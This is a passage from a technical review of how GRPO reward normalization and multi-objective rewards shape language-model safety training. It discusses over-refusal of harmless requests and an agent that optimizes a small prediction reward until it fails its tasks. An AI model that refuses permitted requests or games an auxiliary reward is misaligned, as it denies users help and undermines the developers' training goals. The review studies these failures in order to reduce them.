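| Mixed | 0.02, 0.03, 0.97, 0.98 | −1.01, −0.99, 0.99, 1.01 | −0.48, −0.47, 0.47, 0.48 |
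| All unsafe | 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.010 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 | −0.003, −0.002, −0.001, 0.006 |

In the group with both safe and unsafe responses, the update works as intended. It raises the probability of the safe responses and lowers that of the unsafe ones, and dividing by the standard deviation only doubles the size of the update.

In the all-safe group, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies a reward gap of 0.009 until the group affects the update as much as the mixed group does. Without the division, the all-safe group has almost no effect. The response that scores 0.999 is the one the classifier most easily recognizes as safe, which will often be the plainest refusal.

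The all-unsafe group gets exactly the same advantages as the all-safe group because the formula uses only differences between scores. When these differences are divided by the group's standard deviation, training strongly promotes the response that scored 0.010, although it is also harmful and may only open with a warning. This could still be progress if the classifier ranks responses by how harmful they are, since a policy that becomes more cautious may eventually produce a safe answer. But a classifier trained on two-valued labels learns little about which harmful responses are worse. Without the division, the policy learns almost nothing from this group, and if the reward is only 0 or 1, it learns nothing with or without the division.

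Not dividing by the standard deviation helps only if the reward is a probability. Classifiers usually compute log-odds first, which don't saturate. In log-odds, the top response is 1.65 above the mean in the all-safe group, 1.29 in the all-unsafe group and 3.89 in the mixed group. Using log-odds with centred advantages therefore restores much of the influence of the two uniform groups.

Groups in which every response is safe, or every response is unsafe, become common once a policy behaves consistently. If each response to a prompt is safe with probability 0.5, about 99% of groups of eight contain both safe and unsafe responses. At a probability of 0.01 or 0.99, only 8% do.

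### How over-refusal follows

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and all four answers in the group are safe. Three helpful answers name a toxic gas and score 0.990 to 0.992, while a refusal scores 0.999. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the refusal an advantage of +1.70, and the three helpful answers lose probability. Without the division, the refusal's advantage is +0.006, less than the 0.04 by which the KL penalty in *DeepSeekMath* could pull it down.

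Refusals can also spread without such a gap. Training on harmful prompts makes refusal wording more likely, and because the same weights produce every answer, some of this change carries over to harmless requests that look similar. A safety reward does little to reverse it, since refusals and helpful answers to these requests score about the same. The KL penalty resists it somewhat, because the policy is moving away from the opening words of a helpful answer.

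A more direct remedy is to score refusals of harmless requests lower than helpful answers. DeepSeek assigned each general request to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset, and a refusal would normally score badly on a request in the helpfulness dataset. If a harmless request ended up in the safety dataset, refusing it would not have been penalized in this way.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside evaluation, found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and reported some evidence that R1 is much less safe than DeepSeek-V3. It attributed this to a lack of extensive safety training, which is consistent with R1's final training stage having only 400 steps to cover reasoning, helpfulness and safety. R1's mathematics scores rose during that stage, but the rule-based reasoning rewards were still active, so the rise doesn't show how safety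 training alone would have affected those scores.

### A safety classifier as the reward

Lee and colleagues compared GRPO, using Llama-Guard-3's score as the reward, to supervised training on data that the model writes itself. In their supervised method, ThinkSafe, a frozen copy of the model receives each harmful prompt after an instruction to treat the prompt as harmful and refuse it. The copy then writes its reasoning and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction. The researchers discard any response that Llama-Guard-3 classifies as unsafe and train the model on the rest, with the instruction removed.

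The comparison with GRPO used only the smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt, divided by the standard deviation and used a KL coefficient of 0.04. Its reward combined the classifier's probability with a format reward of 0 or 1 for marking the reasoning section correctly. A third method, on-policy self-distillation, also samples from the current policy but trains every token towards what the frozen model predicts when given the refusal instruction.

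| | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 48.2 | 45.0 | |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |

The safety average is the mean of four percentages. Three are the rates of harmful responses to the harmful requests in HarmBench, StrongREJECT, and WildJailbreak. The fourth is the refusal rate on the 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. The reasoning average covers two sets of mathematics problems, the AIME 2024 competition problems, and the GPQA science questions.

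GRPO preserved reasoning but reduced safety error only about half as much as the best alternative. ThinkSafe lowered the mean harmful-response rate from 62.6% to 37.4%, while refusals on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 6.4%. To match that harmful-response rate, GRPO would have had to refuse about 36% of XSTest prompts. Self-distillation also learned from its own samples and did about as well as ThinkSafe, so the weakness probably lies in GRPO's training signal. The format reward may have made it worse. If the safety and format rewards are added and one of eight harmful responses has a broken format, that response gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the other seven get about +0.38 each, so training makes those seven harmful responses more likely.

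The harmful-response evaluation was not independent of training, because Llama-Guard-3 judged the responses and also supplied GRPO's reward and filtered ThinkSafe's data. A different classifier, WildGuard, judged XSTest. Using Llama-Guard-3 as both reward and judge should have favored GRPO, so GRPO's worse result is more convincing. When WildGuard filtered ThinkSafe's data instead, the safety average was almost the same, at 29.8.

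*Beyond SFT* (2025) argues for reinforcement learning over supervised safety training, partly because too much supervised training can damage reasoning. Lee and colleagues' results support this when the training data comes from other models. Training the same 0.6-billion-parameter model on SafeChain, whose examples come from the full-size R1, lowered its reasoning average from 45.0 to 39.9, while training on ThinkSafe's own data lowered it by 1 point. Supervised training can also cause far more over-refusal than GRPO does. DirectRefusal, which trains on short refusals with a fixed line of reasoning, raised refusals on XSTest to 83.6%.

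### Groups that teach nothing

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied why GRPO makes slow progress on safety. They first trained Qwen3 and R1-style models on harmful prompts with a reward of 0 or 1. In half of the groups of eight, all responses were unsafe, so every advantage was zero. They call this advantage collapse. On difficult prompts, the unsafe-response rate stayed high while the unsafe answers grew more varied in meaning, which they call unsafe diversification.

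Their explanation for the growing variety involves an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over more answers, which they add to GRPO's objective with weight $\lambda_H$. When all advantages are zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty, with weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$, affect the policy. Chen and colleagues prove that if every response within reach is unsafe, the best policy for these two terms is

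$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}.$$

They set both weights to 1, so $\alpha$ is one half. If the reference model assigns 90% probability to one harmful answer and 10% to another, the optimal policy assigns them 75% and 25%.

This depends on the entropy bonus, which the standard GRPO objective lacks. With $\lambda_H = 0$, the optimal policy is the reference model, so its responses become no more varied. The theorem also assumes that no safe response is available to the policy. If the reference model gave one harmful answer 99% of the probability and a refusal 1%, the formula would raise the refusal to 9%, and groups containing both would become more common. The proof therefore explains how harmful answers can become more varied, but it doesn't show that an entropy bonus keeps a policy unsafe.

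### Beacon

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, Beacon, changes GRPO in four ways:

- It sorts the responses in a group by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest and so on inward, and drops the quarter of the pairs with the smallest gap. In a group of eight, this always removes the two middle responses.
- On harmful prompts, it adds a supervised term that raises the probability of a safe reference response, taken from ThinkSafe's data. This term still works when all the advantages are zero.
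- It scores harmful prompts for safety alone. On harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, utility and honesty scores.
- On harmless prompts, it adds a further KL penalty towards the model as it was before safety training.

Beacon's scoring rule for harmless prompts favors helpful answers over refusals. Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.5 for honesty, and a helpful answer scores 0.8 on all three. The refusal would win on safety alone, 0.9 to 0.8, but the helpful answer wins under Beacon's rule, 0.8 to 0.5. To apply this rule, the trainer has to know in advance which prompts are harmful.

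The scores come from ArmoRM, a preference reward model with separate outputs for the three qualities. ArmoRM produced the weakest gains in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison of helpfulness rewards. The runs lasted 4,500 steps, with nine prompts and 72 responses per step.

The table gives the mean harmful-response rate over the same three benchmarks, the refusal rate on XSTest, and the reasoning average, all in percent. The R1-Distill models are smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

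| | Before | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, harmful responses | 29.8 | 33.0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Over-refusal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | 74.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful responses | 26.0 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Over-refusal | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | 76.1 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| R1-Distill-7B, harmful responses | 57.9 | 30.8 | 39.2 | 21.5 |
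| Over-refusal | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 67.5 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B, harmful responses | 52.0 | 13.0 | 24.9 | 8.2 |
| Over-refusal | 0.4 | 25.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Reasoning | 67.7 | 63.3 | 67.6 | 67.9 |

With plain GRPO, over-refusal increased as harmful responses decreased. On Qwen3-4B, harmful responses became slightly more common and over-refusal did not change. On R1-Distill-8B, GRPO cut harmful responses by 39 points, but the model refused a quarter of the harmless prompts and lost 4 points in reasoning. This is consistent with the policy becoming safer mainly by learning to refuse.

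GRPO produced fewer harmful responses than ThinkSafe on both R1-Distill models and far more on both Qwen3 models. ThinkSafe relies on the model's existing safety knowledge, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and the R1-Distill models may have less of it. The ThinkSafe figures are the same to two decimal places as those Lee and colleagues reported, so the table isn't an independent replication of their result.

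Beacon did best on nearly every measure. It had the lowest harmful-response rate on all four models, and its over-refusal rate never exceeded 1.2%. Four automated jailbreak attacks succeeded against Beacon 1.33% of the time on average, compared with about 6.6% for ThinkSafe and 11.8% for GRPO. The reasoning gains deserve less weight. Beacon raised Qwen3-8B's GPQA score from 50.7 to 61.3, but DirectRefusal raised it to 59.4, and training on canned refusals is very unlikely to teach graduate-level science. Something else about the fine-tuning, perhaps the answer format, probably explains much of the increase.

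Chen and colleagues' evaluation was more independent than Lee and colleagues'. ArmoRM provided the reward, and Llama-Guard-3 judged whether responses were harmful, although it had also filtered the reference answers. Chen and colleagues then had GPT-6 and human annotators judge the Qwen3-8B models. With the standard classifiers, the safety average, which includes over-refusal, was 1.88 for Beacon and 15.52 for GRPO. The averages were 2.10 and 16.45 when GPT-6 judged the responses, and 1.94 and 16.78 when the annotators did.

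Their ablation on Qwen3-8B gives the most direct evidence on what prevents over-refusal.

| Beacon variant | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|
| Filtering only | 10.2 |
| Filtering and safe references | 14.4 |
| Both, plus the extra KL penalty | 7.8 |
| Both, plus the separate scoring of harmless prompts | 6.6 |
| All four changes | 1.2 |

Stronger safety training raised over-refusal, and either protection against it removed only about half of it when used alone. The ablation's safety averages are harder to trust because they seem to cover different benchmarks. The full method's average of 1.88 includes XSTest, which measures over-refusal. The variant with 14.4% over-refusal has a reported average of 2.36, but that rate alone would add 3.6 points to a mean of four benchmarks. By another of the paper's measures, the full method gave safe responses to only 50.6% of harmful prompts, which is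 hard to reconcile with a harmful-response rate of 2% on the benchmarks.

The diagnosis doesn't fully match the remedy either. ArmoRM's scores are continuous, so an all-unsafe group would almost never tie. Dividing by the standard deviation gives at least one response in such a group an advantage of size 1 or more, unless the scores are closer together than the small constant in the divisor. A harmful response then gets a positive advantage, as in the table of invented scores. Chen and colleagues mention this possibility, which might also explain why three methods that other researchers designed for collapsed advantages (GDPO, NGRPO and MDP-GRPO) did no better than plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B, with safety averages of 16.1 to 16.5 against 15.5.

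### Rules in place of a learned safety score

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, avoided a learned score during training. Their method is for models that read images as well as text, where a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can combine into a harmful request. The model first reasons about the request and states whether the image, the text and the combination are safe. It then answers or refuses. The reward is

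$$R = F\,(0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behavior}}),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The tag reward is zero if the verdict on the combination is wrong. If that verdict is right, the tag reward is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each correct verdict on the image and the text. The behavior reward is 1 if the verdict on the combination is right and the model also refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

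On a harmless request, an answer whose verdicts are all correct scores 1, while a refusal with the same verdicts scores 0.5, so the rule directly penalizes over-refusal. Rewards can take only seven values, at least 0.125 apart, so responses often tie. A group in which every response is fully correct produces no update.

The rules still depend on a language model. GPT-5 rated each of about 3,000 image-text pairs from 0 to 10 for safety, and Rong and colleagues kept only pairs with clear ratings and high stated confidence. A wrong label would teach the wrong behavior on that pair, but the model being trained could not change the label by rewording its response. The check for refusals is weaker because it looks for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". A harmful answer that begins with an apology would pass as a refusal, and a helpful answer about unsafe ladders could fail because it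 contains the word "unsafe".

Rong and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL models with standard GRPO in groups of eight, including the division of advantages by each group's reward standard deviation. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used to compute the reward, scored the responses for safety and identified refusals.

| | Jailbreak defense | Refusals of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
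| 4B before | 90.6 | 27.0 | 76.3 |
| 4B, supervised training on VLGuard data | 96.9 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 4B, SafeGRPO | 99.2 | 24.3 | 78.1 |
| 8B before | 89.3 | 21.0 | 78.0 |
| 8B, supervised training on VLGuard data | 97.0 | 95.0 | 16.9 |
| 8B, SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

SafeGRPO improved safety without measurable harm to general ability on five benchmarks of visual understanding and reasoning. Refusals fell slightly on MOSSBench, a 300-prompt test of over-refusal, but the drops are within chance, so the safest reading is that over-refusal didn't change. The judge for that test is also told to treat phrases such as "I'm sorry" as signs of refusal, much as the training rule does. A policy that learned to avoid those phrases on harmless requests would therefore look less restrictive even if it were no more helpful.

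Rong and colleagues did not train a version with a learned safety score, so their result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using rules and how much from including harmless requests on which a refusal loses half the reward. A learned reward can also penalize refusing harmless requests, as Beacon shows.

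## Combining several rewards in one group

Beacon and SafeGRPO both turn several scores into one reward before GRPO computes advantages. The most common way is to add the scores, perhaps with weights, and normalize the total. A reward's influence then depends on both its weight and how widely its scores spread within the group.

Suppose that within one group, a helpfulness model's scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and a harmlessness model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, their variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.0^2+0.1^2}$, or about 2.002. GRPO divides by this number, which leaves the helpfulness part of the advantages with a standard deviation of almost 1 and the harmlessness part with 0.05. If both sets of scores are also normally distributed, the answer with the higher total also has the higher harmlessness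 score in only 51.6% of pairs.

A slight conflict between the two aims is enough to turn training against harmlessness. If $\rho$ is the correlation between helpfulness $h$ and harmlessness $s$ within the group, the covariance of harmlessness with the total $h+s$ is

$$\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_s + \sigma_s^2,$$

which is negative when $\rho < -\sigma_s/\sigma_h$. Here the threshold is −0.05. If the more helpful answers tend to be even a little less harmless, the total favors the less harmless ones.

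Multiplying the harmlessness score by 20 would balance this group but not others. On a prompt that draws both safe and unsafe answers, the harmlessness scores might have a spread of 2.0, which the same weight would increase to 40. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO with several objectives tends to optimize one to the detriment of the rest. Its method sets the weights automatically from the variance of each reward, and it did better than GRPO on a simple bandit problem, on translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, and on instruction following.

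### When the main reward ties

A small reward can also take over a group completely. Suppose every answer gets the same main reward $C$, and the trainer adds a second score $s_i$ with a small positive coefficient $\lambda$, so that $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$. Then

$$R_i - \mu = \lambda(s_i - \bar s), \qquad \sigma = \lambda\,\sigma_s,$$

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

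The coefficient cancels, so a weight of 0.001 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1, as long as $\lambda\sigma_s$ stays well above the small constant in the divisor.

Verifiers often give every response in a group the same verdict. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups for Big-Math. If a developer added a preference score to the verdict with a weight of 0.01, perhaps to keep the solutions readable, those groups would train the policy on the preference score alone, at full strength.

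Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, documented a severe case of this. Wang trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with groups of four attempts of up to 50 steps each. Finishing the task earned 10 and failing earned 0. At every step the agent also predicted its next observation, and a program checked the prediction. The agent received an extra reward of 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over a whole attempt, this extra reward added up to at most 0.1, compared with 10 for success.

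Every run that combined the prediction reward with the usual division by the group's standard deviation collapsed. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 0.7% of test games, against 42.9% without the prediction reward, and the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models fell to zero. Many groups contain only failed attempts, which differ only in their prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. Division scales these differences up to the size of those in groups that include successes. The policy then drifts towards situations it can predict easily, until its predictions are perfect, but it fails more tasks and so produces more groups of failures.

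Wang tested the cancelling coefficient at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three runs ended at 0% or 1% success, and their largest advantages in all-failure groups were between 7 and 9. These advantages exceed the limit for a group of four because the trainer pooled the individual steps of all four attempts, up to 200 numbers. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 test games.

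| | Success |
|---|---|
| No extra reward, with division | 42.9 |
| Extra reward, with division | 0.7 |
| Extra reward, with division, dropping groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7 |
| Extra reward, centred only | 52.9 |
| No extra reward, centred only | 57.9 |

Either removing the division or dropping the all-failure groups prevented the collapse. With centred advantages, the extra reward was harmless but brought no measurable benefit. When Wang removed the division from a run that had already collapsed, the policy did not recover.

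A learned reward model makes random errors and errors that the policy can learn to exploit. In another control, Wang tested random error alone by replacing the small extra reward for prediction with random numbers of the same variance. Success during training fell from about 49% to 23%, but the policy did not collapse as it had when it could learn to raise the score.

A program computed all these rewards, the models all came from the Qwen3 family, and most variants had a single run. The same collapse occurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop whose main reward is a continuous matching score. Success fell from 60.4% to 1.0% in an easy version and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a hard one. The collapse only requires the main reward to vary much less than the extra one. It could therefore also occur with a preference model, even though its scores almost never tie exactly.

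### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, change the order of operations. Their method normalizes each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

$r_{k,i}$ is answer $i$'s score on reward $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward in the group. The trainer then normalizes the sums across the whole batch. Each group's sums already average zero, so this step only divides them all by the same number, which keeps the advantages from growing as rewards are added. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

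The paper mainly argues that GRPO loses information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose each group has two answers, scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If one answer fails both checks, GRPO gives the other +1 whether it passes one check or both. GDPO gives it +1 for passing one check and +2 for passing both.

The table shows how the order of operations changes the influence of harmlessness in the earlier example. Each entry is the standard deviation of the harmlessness part of the advantages, before GDPO's batch step.

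| | Helpfulness spread 2.0 | Helpfulness tied | Helpfulness tied, harmlessness weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then centre and divide | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Add, then centre only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| GDPO | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

GDPO makes the weights meaningful again, because a tie in one reward no longer inflates the others. Wang tried a version of this on ALFWorld. The policy didn't collapse, but its success rates in two runs were 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% without the prediction reward. That reward still acted at a tenth of full strength in every group, even when the predictions barely differed.

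GDPO also changes the weights of whole groups. With two equally weighted rewards whose correlation within the group is $\rho$, the combined advantages have a variance of $2+2\rho$. Their standard deviation is 1.90 when the correlation is 0.8 and only 0.63 when it is −0.8, so prompts on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict count for less. At a correlation of −1, all the advantages are zero. This happens when three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one check and 0, 0, 1 on another, because the normalized scores on one check are exactly the negatives of those on the other. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages in this example, where the totals tie, but with equal weights it doesn't.

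The most informative experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured how well the calls matched the correct ones. The other was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 100 steps with groups of four answers, and the figures are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use.

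| | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without division | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

GDPO leads GRPO by 2.6 points on accuracy and 4.3 on format, but on a 3-billion-parameter model the leads shrank to 1.7 and 0.6 points. GRPO without division scored 0% on format because it never learned it. Liu and colleagues call this instability. The difference in scale may have contributed, since the format reward's spread can't exceed 0.5 while the correctness reward's can reach 3. When a group ties on correctness, the model is trained on format at full strength with division, whereas without it the group has little influence on the batch. The effect that ruined Wang's agents could therefore have been useful here, where the small reward measured something the developers actually wanted.

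Adjusting a reward's weight didn't reliably control its influence, even with GDPO. In mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues added a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, which is much easier to earn than a correct answer. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO both maximized the length reward within about 100 steps while correctness dipped, and halving its weight hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. It raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. A developer could make a helpfulness reward conditional on a safety check in the same way, but the paper doesn't test this.

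### GDPO with learned scores

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, programs computed every reward by checking format, length, matching tool calls, passed tests or crashes. A small spread in such rewards usually reflects a real difference, but in a learned score it may be mostly error, as the analysis of noisy scores showed. GDPO gives it full weight anyway. Suppose all the answers in the first example are safe, so that the harmlessness spread of 0.1 is entirely reward model error. This error makes up 0.25% of the variance of the advantages if the trainer adds the scores before normalizing, and half of it with GDPO. Lowering the weight of harmlessness would help on this prompt but hurt on prompts where some answers are dangerous.

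Later work has mostly used GDPO with checkable or partly checkable rewards. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which trains models to judge the safety of AI agents, uses it with three yes-or-no rewards from a deterministic verifier. *APE* (2026), which trains a model to improve prompts for image generators, uses it with scores from a vision-language model that checks images against a list of test points. This scorer is learned, but it is not a model of human preference.

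*GD$^2$PO* (2026) compares GRPO, GDPO and its own extension of GDPO, using one reward for usefulness and one for harmlessness on prompts from HH-RLHF, PKU-Alignment and Alpaca. These rewards are presumably learned, since no program can check usefulness. The best variant of the extension had a higher overall average than the alternatives on both models in this comparison. In Chen and colleagues' safety experiments, GDPO did no better than plain GRPO.

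The best evidence for normalizing learned preference scores separately is the 4-point gain that *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* got from normalizing each plane on its own. However, its planes come from one model trained on one set of preferences, so they are probably more alike in scale and reliability than a helpfulness model and a safety classifier would be. I would not yet treat GDPO as a safe default for adding preference scores.

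### A reward model with four outputs

Some developers train one reward model to rate several qualities and then add the ratings. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small RoBERTa model, trained on human ratings by ordinary regression, to rate politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety from 0 to 1. The paper gave the four ratings equal weight and trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 6,000 adversarial prompts. It used standard GRPO with groups of four and no KL penalty.

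| | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B before | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.5B after | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 7B before | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 7B after | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 14B before | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 14B after | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

All the ratings rose, with safety rising most. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and these ratings, so the increases show that optimization worked but not that the answers improved. The only outside check was a blind comparison on 100 prompts, in which three annotators preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model's answer 72% of the time and the original's 10%. The prompts were all designed to elicit bad behavior, so the study provides little evidence about over-refusal on ordinary requests.

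Li and colleagues also trained a reward model that predicts only the combined score and used it to train the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Safety reached 0.72 instead of 0.70, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.04, and the policy refused somewhat more than necessary. They conclude that separate ratings keep one objective from dominating.

The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. GRPO normalizes the sum of the four ratings, so the policy trains on a single number in both versions. Two reward models that predict the same average can produce different policies only because they make different errors. Predicting four qualities may well make a reward model more accurate, which would be a good reason to do it, but Li and colleagues didn't measure that. The differences are also small and come from the smallest policy, whose reported averages don't match the individual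 ratings (the four starting ratings average 0.51, but the paper gives 0.54). Li and colleagues didn't run PPO or DPO, and they say their remarks on how those methods would have done are speculation.

### Balancing gradients instead of scores

Another approach computes a separate gradient for each reward and combines the gradients. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for helpfulness and harmlessness. It uses PPO, so its results don't come from group-relative advantages, but according to the paper the method would work with any policy-gradient method.

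GAPO builds on multiple-gradient descent, an older technique for finding an update that improves every objective at once. Given the gradients $g_1,\dots,g_m$ of the $m$ objectives, it picks nonnegative weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to 1 and minimize the length of $\sum_k \alpha_k g_k$. The resulting update either improves all the objectives or is zero, in which case no small step would improve them all.

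The drawback is that the shortest gradient dominates. Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 2, the harmlessness gradient has length 0.1, and they are perpendicular. The helpfulness gradient then gets a weight of only 0.0025, so the update consists almost entirely of the harmlessness gradient, even though harmlessness may already be close to its best value. GAPO first divides each gradient by its length (or, in a variant, by the square of its length). In the example, dividing by length gives the two normalized gradients equal weight, and helpfulness improves 20 times as fast as harmlessness.

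GAPO resembles GDPO, but it rescales the gradient of a whole batch instead of the scores in one group. A prompt whose answers are all about equally harmless can therefore contribute little to the harmlessness gradient while other prompts contribute a lot. This no longer helps once the answers to every prompt score about the same on harmlessness, because GAPO then scales up a gradient that is mostly error.

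The experiments trained Mistral-7B with the helpfulness and harmlessness models from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The table gives average scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts; higher is better.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 |
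| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 |

Training for helpfulness alone made most answers harmful, and training for harmlessness alone produced a model that refused most requests. GAPO improved both scores, though its helpfulness score was about 2 points lower than that of the run trained for helpfulness alone.

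These scores again come from the reward models used in training. As a partly independent check, GPT-4o judged results on 129 ordinary and 83 adversarial prompts, and it also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF. The table doesn't include a plain weighted sum, but a separate experiment compared one with a version of GAPO that accepts user-chosen weights. This version did better in most cases when the weights were fairly even (0.4 and 0.6), while the plain sum did slightly better when they were uneven (0.2 and 0.8). All the runs started from the same model.

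### Conflict inside the reward model

Each of these methods needs a separate score for every aim, but many preference models learn helpfulness and harmlessness together and give a single score. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured the drawbacks of this joint training. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the helpfulness preference pairs in HH-RLHF, on its harmlessness pairs, and on both. They used six small architectures from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families and three random seeds, for 54 reward models in total. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the reward model scored the right response highest.

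| | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Refusing unsafe XSTest prompts | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Answering harmless XSTest prompts | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Better answer on AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |

The mixed model kept the helpfulness model's simple preferences and most of the obvious refusals, but it did badly where helpfulness and safety conflict. It got right 57% of the helpfulness cases and 62% of the safety cases that at least one specialized model got right. Random guessing would get 50% on tests with two responses. Even when the mixed model chose correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the specialized models. Standard GRPO would scale the small gaps between its scores back up to full size, along with any noise in them.

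Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the conflict to individual neurons. Of the 10% of neurons with the highest activations for each aim, about half were the same for both, compared with 30% for random picks. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered it by about 1 point or less. On the safety tests, copying the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model from the helpfulness model and from the harmlessness model mostly had opposite effects. On the helpfulness tests, the effect was close to zero.

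These were small models, and the experiments stopped at the reward model without training a policy. Larger reward models may be better able to learn both helpfulness and safety. But no change to the optimizer can correct a wrong ranking. For 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts, the mixed model scored a refusal above a helpful answer. Standard GRPO, centred advantages and ranks would all reinforce the refusal on those prompts, and GDPO has no separate rewards to work with when the reward model gives only one score. Using separate helpfulness and safety models, as in R1's training, avoids the problem, but whoever sorts the prompts must then resolve the conflict between the two aims.

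## Loss of diversity and rewards that counter it

A reward that scores answers one at a time can measure helpfulness and harmlessness, but it cannot detect a loss of variety, because variety is a property of a set of answers. When Li and colleagues at Meta asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct four times to pick a random animal, it named the quokka every time. Such repetition hardly matters for factual questions, but it matters a great deal for brainstorming, fiction or shopping advice. It also hurts GRPO, which learns only from differences among the answers in a group.

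### Why training narrows the range

Sort the possible answers to a prompt into styles. Let $w_k$ be the probability that the policy writes in style $k$, and $\bar r_k$ the average reward of that style. In an idealized version of training, the shares change according to

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big).$$

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, use to explain why image generators trained with GRPO converge on similar pictures. A style spreads if it scores above the current average and shrinks if it scores below. For any two styles, it follows that

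$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \bar r_1 - \bar r_2.$$

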